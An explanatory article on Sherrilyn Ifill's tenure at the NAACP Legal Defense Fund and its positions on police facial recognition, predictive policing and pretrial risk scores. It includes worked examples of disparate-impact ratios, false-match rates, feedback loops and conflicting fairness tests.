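# Sherrilyn Ifill on facial recognition, algorithmic bias and civil rights

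## Who Sherrilyn Ifill is and what record she left on technology

Sherrilyn Ifill is an American civil rights lawyer and law professor. From January 2013 to March 2022 she headed the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (LDF), a legal organisation that works for racial equality. In those years American police forces took up facial recognition, software that compares a face in an image with stored faces and returns possible matches. Some also bought programs that forecast crime from past police data. Many courts began to consult computed risk scores when deciding whom to release before trial, and Facebook became a main channel for political speech. The LDF took positions on all of these developments. Ifill argued some of them herself and left others to her staff or to coalitions, so not every LDF or coalition document records her own words.

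### From voting rights cases to Howard University

Ifill, born in New York in 1962, finished law school at New York University in 1987 and began her career with a fellowship at the American Civil Liberties Union. She joined the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF) as an assistant counsel in 1988 and litigated voting rights cases there for five years, according to its biography *Sherrilyn Ifill (LDF 2013-2022)*. AFRO's *Ifill Named to Head NAACP Legal Defense Fund* highlights one of those cases, *Houston Lawyers' Association v. Attorney General of Texas*, which challenged the way Texas elects its judges. The Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act covered elections of trial judges. At the time a plaintiff could win under Section 2 by proving a discriminatory result, without proving that any official had intended it, and many civil rights complaints about software rest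 on the same idea.

In 1993 she moved to the University of Maryland School of Law in Baltimore. She taught civil procedure and constitutional law there for twenty years and started several law clinics, including one on the legal barriers people face after leaving prison. Her book on the legacy of lynching, *On the Courthouse Lawn*, came out in 2007.

Biographies differ by a year on when Ifill began leading the LDF. The organisation announced her appointment on 19 November 2012, and both AFRO and *Leading Civil Rights Attorney and Law Prof. Sherrilyn Ifill* (Leaming, 2012), a report from the day of the announcement, said she would take over in January 2013. She therefore started in 2013, the year that the LDF and her present employer also use. In November 2021, *Sherrilyn Ifill to Step Down After Nearly a Decade of LDF Leadership* (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2021) announced that she would leave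 the following spring and that her deputy, Janai Nelson, would succeed her. Nelson took over in March 2022.

Ifill then held a Ford Foundation fellowship and a visiting professorship at Harvard Law School. She is now the Vernon Jordan Distinguished Professor in Civil Rights at Howard University's law school, where she founded the 14th Amendment Center for Law & Democracy (Howard University, 2026). The Fourteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1868 after the Civil War, guarantees birthright citizenship, due process and equal protection of the laws. The film director Ava DuVernay joined Ifill for the public conversation that launched the centre (The Dig, *Ava DuVernay Joins Howard University in Launching 14th Amendment Center*), and Ifill features prominently in DuVernay's documentary *14th*, which Netflix released in late 2026. The centre mostly publishes on constitutional history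 and democracy. In *We Are the Founders of the Next Iteration of Our Democracy*, an October 2026 message on the centre's site, Ifill (2026) traced the ideas behind the amendment to enslaved people, abolitionists and suffragists who had worked on them for decades before Congress drafted it.

### What the LDF does and what its head decides

Thurgood Marshall, later the first Black justice of the Supreme Court, founded the LDF in 1940 as the legal arm of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). The two have been entirely separate organisations since 1957, so a position of one is not a position of the other. The shared initials still cause mix-ups, and the LDF ends its press releases, including *LDF President and Director-Counsel Sherrilyn Ifill Calls on Congress* (June 2020), by asking reporters to call it "the NAACP Legal Defense Fund or LDF".

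The LDF mainly files lawsuits. It also lobbies legislators and agencies, writes to them about pending decisions, and runs a research arm, the Thurgood Marshall Institute. It focuses on criminal justice, economic justice, education and political participation. It does not treat technology as a separate area, and its work on police software grew out of its older work on policing.

The head of the LDF has the title of president and director-counsel. Public descriptions of the job are short. The Nation's *Janai Nelson* (2025), an author profile of Ifill's successor, describes Nelson as leading the organisation's "strategic vision, program, and operations". On that description, the director-counsel chooses which causes the LDF takes up and answers for what it says in public. Ifill was therefore responsible for the letters and comments the LDF sent out while she ran it, but that does not establish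 that she wrote them or would have worded every sentence the same way.

### Whose words are whose

The best evidence of Ifill's own views is what she published or delivered under her name alone, including an op-ed about Facebook and two appearances before House committees in 2020, in June on policing and in September on the Justice Department. The testimony calls for some caution, because a witness who testifies as president of an organisation also speaks for it and staff commonly help draft such statements, although Ifill put her name to the text and answered for it in person.

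Joint statements are weaker evidence, because a text that several organisations must approve tends to settle on what all of them can accept and gives little idea of which lines mattered most to any one of them. In June 2020 Ifill signed The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Leaders’ Statement on Justice in Policing Act*, a response to a police reform bill then before Congress. Derrick Johnson, the president of the NAACP, also signed it. A year later Hewitt, Ifill and Henderson (2021), with other civil rights leaders, urged Congress to pass a comprehensive policing bill. They said they had co-written that statement, which is a stronger claim than having signed it.

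The LDF published most of its detailed writing on technology in its own name or under the names of people other than Ifill. The central document is a July 2021 letter to a House subcommittee in which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) opposed all police use of facial recognition. A footnote lists earlier work on related subjects. Nelson, then Ifill's deputy, testified in April 2019 before a New York City task force on automated decision systems. In February 2021 the LDF complained in writing about how the New York police were complying with the POST Act, a city law that requires the department to disclose its surveillance tools. That month it also joined the Bronx Defenders, the Center for Constitutional Rights and the Legal Aid Society in a comment on the department's gang database and its software for mapping social networks.

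The LDF was therefore active on police technology during Ifill's term, but other people usually spoke for it. She does not seem to have published her own essay on facial recognition. Commentators who write that "Ifill argued" something about it are in most cases attributing the LDF's words to her.

### The September 2020 testimony

Ifill's testimony of 24 September 2020 is a good test of her record on technology because it is long, it is her own, and it deals with the federal office that would handle many complaints about discriminatory police software. The hearing was on the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which enforces federal anti-discrimination law. Ifill appeared with Catherine Lhamon, the chair of the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, according to the House Judiciary Committee's witness list.

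Ifill (2020), in *Testimony of Sherrilyn Ifill*, argued that the division had largely stopped enforcing civil rights law since 2017 and had in some cases changed sides. She began with voting. Until 2013, many states and counties, most of them in the South, had to get federal approval before they changed any voting rule. The Supreme Court ended that system in *Shelby County v. Holder* by striking down the formula that determined which places it covered. Ifill reported that the department had considered 44,790 voting changes in the three years before the ruling and had refused approval for 700 between 1982 and 2006. After the ruling, the government could still sue under Section 2, but only case by case and usually after a rule had been adopted. By her account, the Trump administration had filed no such suits against the kind of change that the approval system would have stopped, and it had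 pulled out of a case against a Texas law requiring voters to show photo identification.

She made a similar comparison on policing. A 1994 law, passed after Los Angeles officers beat the motorist Rodney King, lets the attorney general investigate whole police departments for a "pattern or practice" of unconstitutional conduct. Up to 2017, the department opened about 69 investigations under the law and reached 40 reform agreements. The Obama administration alone opened 25 investigations. The Trump administration had opened one, into a single unit of the police in Springfield, Massachusetts. In November 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions restricted consent decrees, the court-supervised agreements that usually end such investigations. On education, she criticised the withdrawal of federal guidance on school discipline and the division's opposition to affirmative action at Harvard and Yale.

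The main text of Ifill's September testimony does not mention facial recognition, surveillance or algorithms, and neither does the LDF's summary of her June 2020 testimony on policing. The subject of the September hearing partly explains the omission, since none of the Civil Rights Division's eleven sections is for technology. But Ifill also discussed matters well outside the division's caseload, including the president's remarks about how officers should handle people under arrest, so she could have raised police software if she had thought it urgent that day. One hearing is weak evidence of her priorities, but it is clear that this testimony does not support any claim about her view of facial recognition.

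Ifill's testimony bears indirectly on software. She told the subcommittee that the division's retreat had forced groups like the LDF to litigate, investigate and collect data in its place, and that this was "not a model that can be sustained". A private group that wants to challenge a police algorithm must do the same work, and must first find out that the police are using one.

### Unequal treatment and unequal effect

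In the passage on school discipline, Ifill cited research that Black pupils were 3.8 times more likely than others to receive an out-of-school suspension. Such a gap could reflect either of two legal wrongs. One is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of race or another protected trait, as when a school suspends Black pupils for conduct it forgives in white pupils. The other is disparate impact, which is an unjustified unequal effect on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. A school could cause this by applying to everybody a rule that falls harder on Black pupils and does little to keep order. Ifill's complaint leaned towards disparate treatment. She said that pupils of colour did not misbehave more than their white classmates, and that schools often punished them for subjective offences that white pupils got away with.

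The LDF did much to establish disparate impact as a legal claim. Its lawyers represented the Black workers in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 case about a North Carolina power company that required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. The Supreme Court held that such requirements could violate employment law even if the company meant no harm, unless they were related to the work. The idea applies well to software because a program can leave race out entirely and still sort people by things that correlate with race in America, such as an address or an arrest record.

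Suppose a program screens applicants for some benefit, a flat or a loan, and approves 60% of the white applicants and 30% of the Black ones. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives the ratio that lawyers often start from:

30% ÷ 60% = 0.5

Black applicants pass half as often. If the designers used race as an input, or chose another input in order to exclude Black applicants, that is disparate treatment, and would be even if the ratio were 0.9. If they did neither, the ratio is reason to investigate disparate impact.

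A court would first want to know whether the effect is large enough to count, which depends on the number of people as well as on the ratio. With ten applicants in each group, six white and three Black approvals could easily be luck, because a program that picked nine of the twenty at random would approve three or fewer Black applicants about 18% of the time. With a thousand in each group, approved at the same rates, luck is no longer a serious explanation. Under a well-known rule of thumb, the four-fifths benchmark, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The program in the example has a ratio of 0.5 and would have to approve 48% of Black applicants to reach 0.8. But the benchmark comes from 1978 federal guidance on how employers select workers, and it is not a general legal test. It also works badly where refusals or errors are rare. A program that approves 99% of white applicants and 96%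 of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.97, well above the benchmark, even though it rejects Black applicants four times as often.

A practice with a large effect may still be justified. A lender could show that the program predicts who will repay, and that the inputs behind the gap are the ones that predict repayment. Overall accuracy would be a weak defense if the lender never checked whether the software was accurate for Black applicants.

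The lender could still lose if another method would serve it as well and do less harm. Suppose an engineer removes the applicant's postcode from the inputs, and the approval rates move to 58% and 50% while defaults stay the same. The ratio is now 0.86, and the lender has little reason to keep the old version. This kind of comparison is fairly easy with software for anyone who can rerun the program with different inputs, but outsiders rarely have access to the program and its data.

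Whether a plaintiff can win by showing only an unequal effect depends on the law they sue under. The most important statute for police technology is Title VI of the 1964 Civil Rights Act. It forbids organisations that take federal money to discriminate by race, colour or national origin, and so it covers the many police departments that receive Justice Department grants.

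## Why the Legal Defense Fund opposed police facial recognition

In a letter of 20 July 2021, the LDF told a House subcommittee on crime that no police force should use facial recognition. This request to Congress was much broader than a Title VI complaint, which deals with one police department at a time. The subcommittee had held a hearing on the technology a week earlier. Lisa Cylar Barrett, the LDF's director of policy, signed the letter with her colleagues Puneet Cheema and Katurah Topps. Ifill led the organisation at the time but did not sign.

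Ifill does not appear to have called for such a ban in her own name. She did discuss "the rise of artificial intelligence in policing" with the former federal prosecutor Preet Bharara in May 2018, according to the show notes of CAFE, which publishes his podcast. In the same interview she called discretion "the fertile soil of bias", speaking about a Starbucks employee who had called the police on two Black customers and the officers who arrested them.

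A year later she recorded a podcast with Barry Friedman, a legal scholar who directs the Policing Project. The project's *Friedman, Ifill Explore Race and Policing in Latest Podcast from ALI* reports that both questioned the assumption that regulating police technology in advance makes it less effective. The project favours such regulation, so its summary may stress the part it agreed with. Even so, she reportedly supported setting rules before police deploy a tool, and the LDF's letter went much further.

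### The argument of the letter

Before discussing the software, the Legal Defense Fund (LDF, 2021) traced American policing back to patrols that controlled enslaved people, and cited Justice Department investigations of the police in Ferguson, Baltimore and New Orleans. It noted that people of colour make up 46% of arrests and 57% of those behind bars. The arrest figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because people of colour were about 42% of the population in the 2020 census. The gap is much wider for Black Americans, who made up about 27% of arrests in the FBI's 2019 figures but 13% of the population. The LDF expected police with this record to use facial recognition as unequally as their older tools. It pointed to New York, where the cameras police can use for facial recognition are concentrated in mostly Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods.

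It then argued that the software makes more mistakes on darker faces and that these mistakes put people in jail. Its main example was Robert Williams, who had testified at the hearing. Detroit police arrested Williams, a Black man, at his home in January 2020 after a false match. The Washington Examiner's *Facial recognition technology comes under congressional scrutiny* (2021) reported that the police had "blurry" footage of another Black man stealing a watch, and that Williams spent about 30 hours in custody.

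Poor images make the problem worse. The LDF wrote that officers could search with almost any image, including artists' sketches, filtered social media photos, and pictures that detectives had edited. In one New York case, an investigator completed a partial face by combining it with a photo of another person's head with a similar-looking hairline and forehead. The software cannot distinguish the real parts of such a picture from the rest, so it might report a match with 95% confidence when only 60% of the face belongs to the suspect. No federal guideline specified how much further evidence police needed before arresting the person the software identified.

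Secrecy made police use of facial recognition hard to challenge. The FBI could search more than 400 million photos, including driver's licence pictures from over fifteen states, and Clearview AI was collecting photos of faces from social media without permission. Police forces published little about how many searches they ran, on whom, or with what result. People who never learn that a program identified them can't contest the match.

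In the LDF's last argument, the signatories wrote that even if the software identified everyone correctly, it would be "still too dangerous to permit its use by law enforcement". A network of cameras with facial recognition could record where people go and whom they meet, even when no one suspects them of wrongdoing. In support, the LDF cited a federal appeals court ruling from the month before, *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*. Baltimore's police had used aircraft to record the movements of everyone outdoors in the city. The court compared this to "attaching an ankle monitor" to every resident and held that the police violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, by accessing the data without a warrant.

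The ruling helps the LDF oppose live tracking through a camera network. It helps much less against the most common police use, in which an officer has one picture of a suspect and searches for a name, because that search does not reconstruct anyone's daily life.

To show the risk to protesters, the LDF cited Derrick Ingram, a Black activist who led a demonstration against police brutality in New York in June 2020. That August, officers identified him by comparing protest footage with online images. More than 50 of them surrounded his apartment, and by his account they brought dogs, drones and two helicopters and stayed for hours. The police later charged him with assault, but the case was dismissed. Unlike Williams, Ingram was apparently the man the police were looking for, so better software would not have helped him. A defender of the technology could answer that finding an assault suspect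 is ordinary police work and that commanders, not a computer, decided to send 50 officers. The LDF would reply that police had used footage of a political demonstration for a search, and that people who know this may stay at home. It did not estimate how many do. It did cite six federal agencies that had run searches on images from that summer's unrest, which the agencies said they did to assist criminal investigations.

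### Where the figure of 10 to 100 times comes from

In the letter, the LDF wrote that Black and Asian people may be 10 to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. The LDF took this figure from a study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests this software. The study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people.

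These programs turn each face into a list of numbers and score how similar two lists are. If the score reaches a set threshold, the program reports a match. In a one-to-one comparison, such as unlocking a phone or checking a passport, the program checks whether two pictures show the same person, and a false match lets an impostor in. In a one-to-many search, it compares one picture with a whole database, and a false match can make an innocent person a suspect.

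NIST's range of 10 to 100 applied to one-to-one comparisons, and the baseline was white people in general rather than white men. In database searches using 1.6 million FBI mugshots, NIST found higher rates of false matches for Black women, but search algorithms from six developers, including Idemia and NEC, showed no detectable difference between groups. The LDF therefore applied NIST's figure for one-to-one comparisons to database searches.

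One-to-one error rates still matter to the police, because many programs search a database by making one comparison after another. Suppose a program makes one false match per million comparisons, and an officer searches a million photos for someone who is not among them:

1,000,000 comparisons × 1 per million = 1 false match on average

1,000,000 comparisons × 10 per million = 10 false matches on average

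At the lower rate, about 63% of such searches would turn up at least one wrong person, and at the higher rate nearly all would. A search of the FBI's 400 million photos would turn up 400 wrong people even at the lower rate. However, Grother and colleagues found that false matches hardly rose with database size in programs from the six developers with even results.

Police investigators can also switch off the threshold, so that the program returns a fixed number of faces, say 50, however poor the resemblance. If the suspect is not in the database, all 50 are wrong, whatever the suspect's race. With this setting, the differences that NIST measured no longer matter, and the outcome depends on the person who reviews the list. Grother and colleagues noted evidence that people often do this badly. They also tested no surveillance footage, the kind of picture that led police to Williams. Their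 results don't give the chance of a wrongful arrest for Black or white suspects.

The LDF's claim that the software is often unable to recognise people with darker skin had weaker support. That is a different error, a missed match, and Black faces had the lowest rate of missed matches in American mugshots. In poorer pictures taken at border crossings, however, the programs missed people born in Africa and the Caribbean more often. *Gender Shades*, a study cited in the letter's footnotes, tested software that guesses a person's sex. Grother and colleagues complained that critics keep citing such work against face recognition, which uses different methods.

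### Better software and more known wrongful arrests

The technology has improved a great deal since 2019. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that error rates in some evaluations have roughly halved every two years. In his slides, Grother, the NIST study's lead author, shows how programs handled two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while ones from 2024 and 2025 found a strong match.

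That progress is in recognising the same person, and the record on false matches between strangers is more mixed. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose results table dates from March 2025, compares groups by age, sex and region of birth. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes that in this testing the group with the most false matches often gets more than 100 times as many as the group with the fewest, although the absolute difference in accuracy is often below 1%. That ratio compares the two extremes, so it is larger than the ratio between Black and white people as a whole. The top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

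The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* draws a broader conclusion, arguing that developers could not have made the differences undetectable if bias were inherent in the technology. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the problem has no technical solution, but it does not help people whose local police use a worse program. A low error rate is also less reassuring when a search makes a million comparisons. NIST sets the threshold in its false-match tests at 3 errors per 100,000 comparisons, which would mean about 30 false matches for a million people of similar age, sex and origin.

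Meanwhile, the number of known wrongful arrests has grown. By January 2025 the Washington Post had found at least eight, according to OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine as of March 2026. A month later Yu and Wessler, two lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), listed fourteen people by name, and by June the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026) put the total at fifteen. The counts differ partly because cases surface late. Kimberlee Williams, the fourteenth person, went to jail in 2021.

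Williams's case bears out much of what the LDF had feared about weak matches and secrecy. She lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, where someone was impersonating bank customers and withdrawing their money. A bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators, and a recipient ran a facial recognition search and replied with Williams's name. Detectives compared the photos by eye, thought the two women looked alike, and obtained warrants without telling the court about the software. Williams spent six months in jail.

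In at least seven of the other cases, police put a photo of the person the software had matched into a lineup. If the match is wrong, a witness is likely to repeat the mistake, because the software has already selected somebody who resembles the culprit, and the other faces in the lineup usually look less like the culprit. The witness then seems to confirm the match independently, even though the software influenced the choice.

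In January 2024, the ACLU (2024) wrote that every publicly known victim was Black. Most still are, although Kimberlee Williams and Robert Dillon, the Florida man in the ACLU's June announcement, are white. The pattern fits the LDF's claim that the software is biased, but it would also appear if the software were unbiased and police searched more often for Black suspects or kept more Black faces in their databases. Fifteen cases are too few to tell these explanations apart, particularly because nobody knows how many others never became public.

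### If the software made no mistakes

Perfect software would end the LDF's objection about misidentification and most of its objection about weak matches, but software that was only equally accurate for all races would not. If a program made false matches at the same rate for everyone, but police ran ten times as many searches on Black suspects as on others, about ten times as many innocent Black people would still come under suspicion.

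The arguments about unequal policing, secrecy and surveillance do not depend on facial recognition making errors. Robert Williams said at the hearing that even if the technology became accurate, he did not want his daughters' faces in a government database or police at their door because of a protest. Lee, who testified for the Leadership Conference, submitted a statement in which 40 advocacy groups also objected to police use "regardless of technical accuracy".

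Unequal policing on its own, though, is an argument against giving the police any effective tool, including fingerprints and DNA tests. The LDF had to explain why facial recognition is different. Its best answer is that a camera can identify people from a distance, in large numbers and without their knowledge. Once accuracy improves, the LDF's case depends mainly on this surveillance argument, which is strongest against live camera networks.

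### Solved crimes and stricter rules

One argument for keeping facial recognition is that it has helped police solve crimes and find missing people. New York's police made 2,878 arrests after facial recognition searches in about their first five years of using the technology. Police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children has used it to find victims of sex trafficking. Supporters told Fortune (2023) that it had been vital in solving killings. It also helped to identify people who stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Arrest totals do not show how many of those arrested were guilty, or how many cases detectives would have solved anyway. But a ban would leave some crimes unsolved and some children missing, and the LDF did not discuss this drawback in its letter.

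Cedric Alexander, a former public safety director in Georgia, told the 2021 hearing that blanket bans were unwarranted, but he wanted police to disclose how they use the software and to audit it. He criticised secrecy much as the LDF did. POGO's *Facial Recognition Technology* reports that a task force of police officials, academics and civil liberties advocates also favoured checks and limits on any police use of the technology. In January 2025 the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the White House science office issued a joint study that made 18 recommendations and stressed safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *Federal joint agency report on law enforcement use of biometrics released*.

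Detroit is the best test of strict rules so far. Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, its police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup, so a witness who repeats the program's error is no longer enough. Indiana has a similar state law. Detroit's searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). Detroit police arrested three of the fourteen people on the ACLU's April list, the last of them in February 2023. The rules may explain why the list includes no later Detroit arrests, or the police may make fewer mistakes simply because they run far fewer searches.

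Elsewhere officers have ignored weaker rules. In a lawsuit over a 2023 arrest in Reno, the officer testified that a match required corroboration and that he had none, Biometric Update reported. In Florence, Kentucky, department policy treated a match only as a lead. According to Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit, a detective there still arrested him for check fraud on a match alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge allowed the suit to continue in November 2026. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and refused, at this stage, to shield the detective from liability. The ruling gives officers a stronger reason to look for other evidence, although a trial court's decision does not bind other courts.

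Bans also have gaps. The LDF itself cited reporting that police under local bans still obtain results from other agencies. Maryland detectives got Kimberlee Williams's name from a bank investigator, so a law that only stopped them from running searches would not have protected her. An effective ban must also cover results that others supply. Even without a ban, a rule requiring corroboration would have helped her, as long as a detective's own quick comparison of two photos did not satisfy it.

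### A permanent ban or a pause

The letter can be read as calling for either a permanent or a temporary ban. Its statement that even accurate software is too dangerous implies a permanent one. But the LDF also warned of harm "until we transform our public safety systems" and urged Congress to deal with police violence and over-policing "before authorizing" the technology, which implies that the ban could end one day. The LDF set no date and no test for when policing would have changed enough, so the difference had little practical effect in 2021. It would matter if a reformed department asked for permission to use the technology. Ending racial disparities would not remove the danger of tracking a whole city, so by that argument the department should still be refused.

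The Legal Defense Fund later took a firmer position in an undated newsletter. It rejected rules, training and transparency standards as substitutes for a ban, because police often break rules and face few consequences. It asked federal, state and local legislatures to prohibit police use of facial recognition and to hold agencies accountable for evading the prohibition, and it did not mention any reform that would allow the ban to be lifted. The organisation has been less absolute about AI in general. In *LDF Encouraged by House Efforts to Acknowledge and Address Bias in AI* (2024), its policy director, Demetria McCain, welcomed a congressional report that called on regulators to use their existing powers.

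### Current law and federal use

Congress has not adopted the LDF's position. A bill to suspend federal use failed to advance in 2020, and its sponsors reintroduced it in June 2021, a month before the letter. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2024) found no federal law that expressly authorised or limited the federal government's use of facial recognition, and no standard federal policy as of July 2024. It also found no comprehensive data on how accurate the technology is in real police work. Some local governments have gone further than Congress, and Yu and Wessler count more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions that ban police use. About a tenth of American police departments use facial recognition.

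Federal agencies use facial recognition extensively. As of September 2024, the FBI and the Marshals Service were using it, Biometric Update reported, and border officers had it for arrivals at every international airport and at every pedestrian crossing on the northern and southwestern borders. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) now uses it to identify people and determine their immigration status, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which warns that a false match could lead to the detention or deportation of an American citizen. A rule about arrest warrants like Detroit's would do little for people ICE misidentifies, since immigration officers often detain people without a judge's warrant.

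In early 2026 the LDF asked Congress to attach conditions to the funding of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department. According to the summary published by YubaNet, the conditions included an end to "unchecked, secretive acquisition" of private surveillance tools and to intrusive data sharing between agencies. The summary does not mention facial recognition by name.

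## Predictive policing, risk scores and the use of civil rights law

Police use facial recognition to identify someone they already suspect. Predictive policing software uses past police data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved, so police can use it to send officers to a street before anyone has reported an offence there. Under Ifill, LDF staff objected mainly to the data. They argued that police records partly reflect where officers chose to look, and that software built on them repeats old discrimination. Ifill herself pressed to make federal police funding depend on compliance with civil rights law, a remedy that might apply to such software.

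### How a forecast can confirm itself

Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug dealing, an offence that police mostly discover while on patrol. The city has 30 patrols, and each one records one offence a month. For years it has sent 20 patrols to the first neighbourhood and 10 to the second, so the records show twice as much crime in the first. Software that assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime will send 20 and 10 again. The new records will then match the forecast, and no one could tell from them that the two neighbourhoods have the same amount of dealing.

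The gap grows if the department concentrates on whichever neighbourhood ranks first. Say it now sends 25 patrols there and 5 to the other. Starting from one month of old records, the first neighbourhood's share of all recorded offences rises each month:

Old records: 20 ÷ 30 = 67%

After one month: 45 ÷ 60 = 75%

After two months: 70 ÷ 90 = 78%

Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this feedback loop in 2016 by running a published version of PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, on drug records from Oakland, California. The program would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates.

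The loop is weaker for burglary or car theft, because victims report those crimes whether or not a patrol is nearby. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, reported in 2018, Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues, who included founders of PredPol, compared days when officers followed the software with days when they followed maps drawn by human analysts. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly. The software apparently made arrests no more unequal than the analysts' maps did, but the analysts also worked from police records.

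### What the LDF told New York

In 2018 New York City set up the Automated Decision Systems Task Force to recommend rules for the software its agencies use in making decisions. Janai Nelson, then Ifill's deputy, spoke at its first public forum on 30 April 2019, according to the task force's *Events* page. StateScoop's *In first meeting, NYC algorithm task force talks racial biases, ‘dirty data’* reports that she wanted the police to stop using algorithms fed with data from stop-and-frisk. Officers using that tactic stopped people on the street, often without good grounds, and a federal judge ruled in 2013 that the city's use of it was unconstitutional.

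In June, the LDF followed up with written testimony, which appears in the AI Now Institute's *New York City Automated Decision System Task Force Comments Compilation* (2019). Officers made 4.4 million stops between 2004 and 2012. About 83% of the stops were of Black or Latino people, who made up just over half of the city's population. Of all stops, 88% led to no further action, so a program that treated stops as a sign of crime would mostly count people whom officers had no reason to arrest or fine.

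Nelson called these records "dirty data" and doubted that anyone could separate the good data from the bad. The LDF wrote that deleting race from the inputs would not be enough, because neighbourhood income or employment history can act as proxies for race. The records were unreliable in other ways too. A federal monitor had found that officers were not reporting all their street stops, and journalists had reported arrest quotas as late as December 2018.

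The LDF asked the city to presume that data from any agency with a history of discrimination are biased, and to make the agency prove otherwise. If the police have such a history and nobody can remove the bias from their data, they could almost never prove this. The proposal therefore comes close to a ban on predictive policing in New York, although the LDF did not call it one.

The LDF warns of "tech washing", the belief that biased data become objective once a computer has processed them. This is its best answer to a police commander who might defend the software by saying that officers have to patrol somewhere and would otherwise choose from the same records. People may question a commander's hunch more readily than a forecast that looks scientific.

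Outsiders also had trouble finding out what the forecasts were. Ángel Díaz of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the task force that the centre had sued the New York police for records of their predictive system. The centre won a court order after a little over a year and got some of the documents almost a year later, but it still did not fully understand how the system worked.

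The Brennan Center for Justice later testified that the task force "fell short of its mandate" and could not produce substantive recommendations. Critics published their own report that December, *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), which listed two LDF lawyers, John Cusick and Katurah Topps, among its contributors.

The LDF's joint comment of February 2021 concerned the New York police's gang database. In its 2019 testimony, the LDF had called this a secret list that wrongly labelled thousands of people as gang members, often without telling them or letting them object. Officers could add someone they reasonably believed to be a member if two independent sources agreed. In its final policy, *Criminal Group Database* (2021), the NYPD defended such intelligence as invaluable to detectives. Its changes to the draft included more detail on how long it keeps the data and on its duties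 under privacy law. A list like this can start a feedback loop about people instead of places. If officers watch the people on it more closely, they record more contacts with them, and those records seem to justify the listing.

### Two coalition statements

The LDF did not sign the best-known civil rights statement on predictive policing, which seventeen organisations issued in August 2016. The ACLU's *Predictive Policing Today* (2016) lists the NAACP among the signatories but not the LDF. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' press release, *Civil Rights and Tech Advocates Sound Alarm on Racial Bias* (2016), names the same groups.

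The signatories wanted police and vendors to disclose how each system worked, independent experts to assess it before wide use, and regular public audits to measure its effects by race and neighbourhood. They did not demand a ban, but they insisted that a computer's output could never add to an officer's grounds for a stop. They also suggested forecasting which officers were likely to commit misconduct, so that departments could offer them training and support. Nelson went further and proposed keeping tainted data out altogether.

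The LDF signed a July 2018 statement on pretrial risk assessments, scores that estimate whether a defendant released before trial will miss court or be rearrested. Many reformers hoped these scores would replace money bail, which keeps people in jail if they cannot pay. The 119 organisations listed in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* wanted to end money bail without using the scores.

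The signatories set conditions for courts that used scores anyway. A tool could recommend release or a hearing, but never detention. Defendants' lawyers had to be able to inspect and challenge the inputs. If an independent audit did not show that the tool had reduced the number of people in jail, the court should withdraw it until its designers fixed it.

Monique Dixon, the LDF's deputy director of policy, said that biased policing distorts the data behind the scores, "making Black and Brown people look riskier than White people". Her comment appears in the coalition's announcement, *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*.

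### Two fairness tests that conflict

The 2018 signatories told courts to choose a measure of fairness and gave two examples. Predictive parity requires a label such as "high risk" to mean the same chance of rearrest in every group, and error rate balance requires the tool to make mistakes equally often in every group. A court usually cannot have both, although each sounds like a minimum requirement.

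In a hypothetical example, a tool labels defendants in two groups of 1,000 as high or low risk. In group A, 50% (500 people) are rearrested, and in group B, 30% (300 people). The tool satisfies predictive parity because each label means the same chance of rearrest in both groups, 60% for high risk and 20% for low risk. These figures determine how many people get each label. If everyone in group A were labeled low risk, the tool would predict 200 rearrests. Each person moved to high risk adds 0.4 to that total, so the tool must label 300 ÷ 0.4 = 750 people high risk to reach 500. In group B, it must label 100 ÷ 0.4 = 250 people high risk to reach 300.

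| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 750 | 250 |
| High risk and rearrested | 450 | 150 |
| High risk but never rearrested | 300 | 100 |
| Everyone never rearrested | 500 | 700 |
| Share of those never rearrested whom the tool wrongly flagged | 60% | 14% |

The opposite error is more common in group B, where the tool labels as low risk 50% of the people who are rearrested, compared with 10% in group A.

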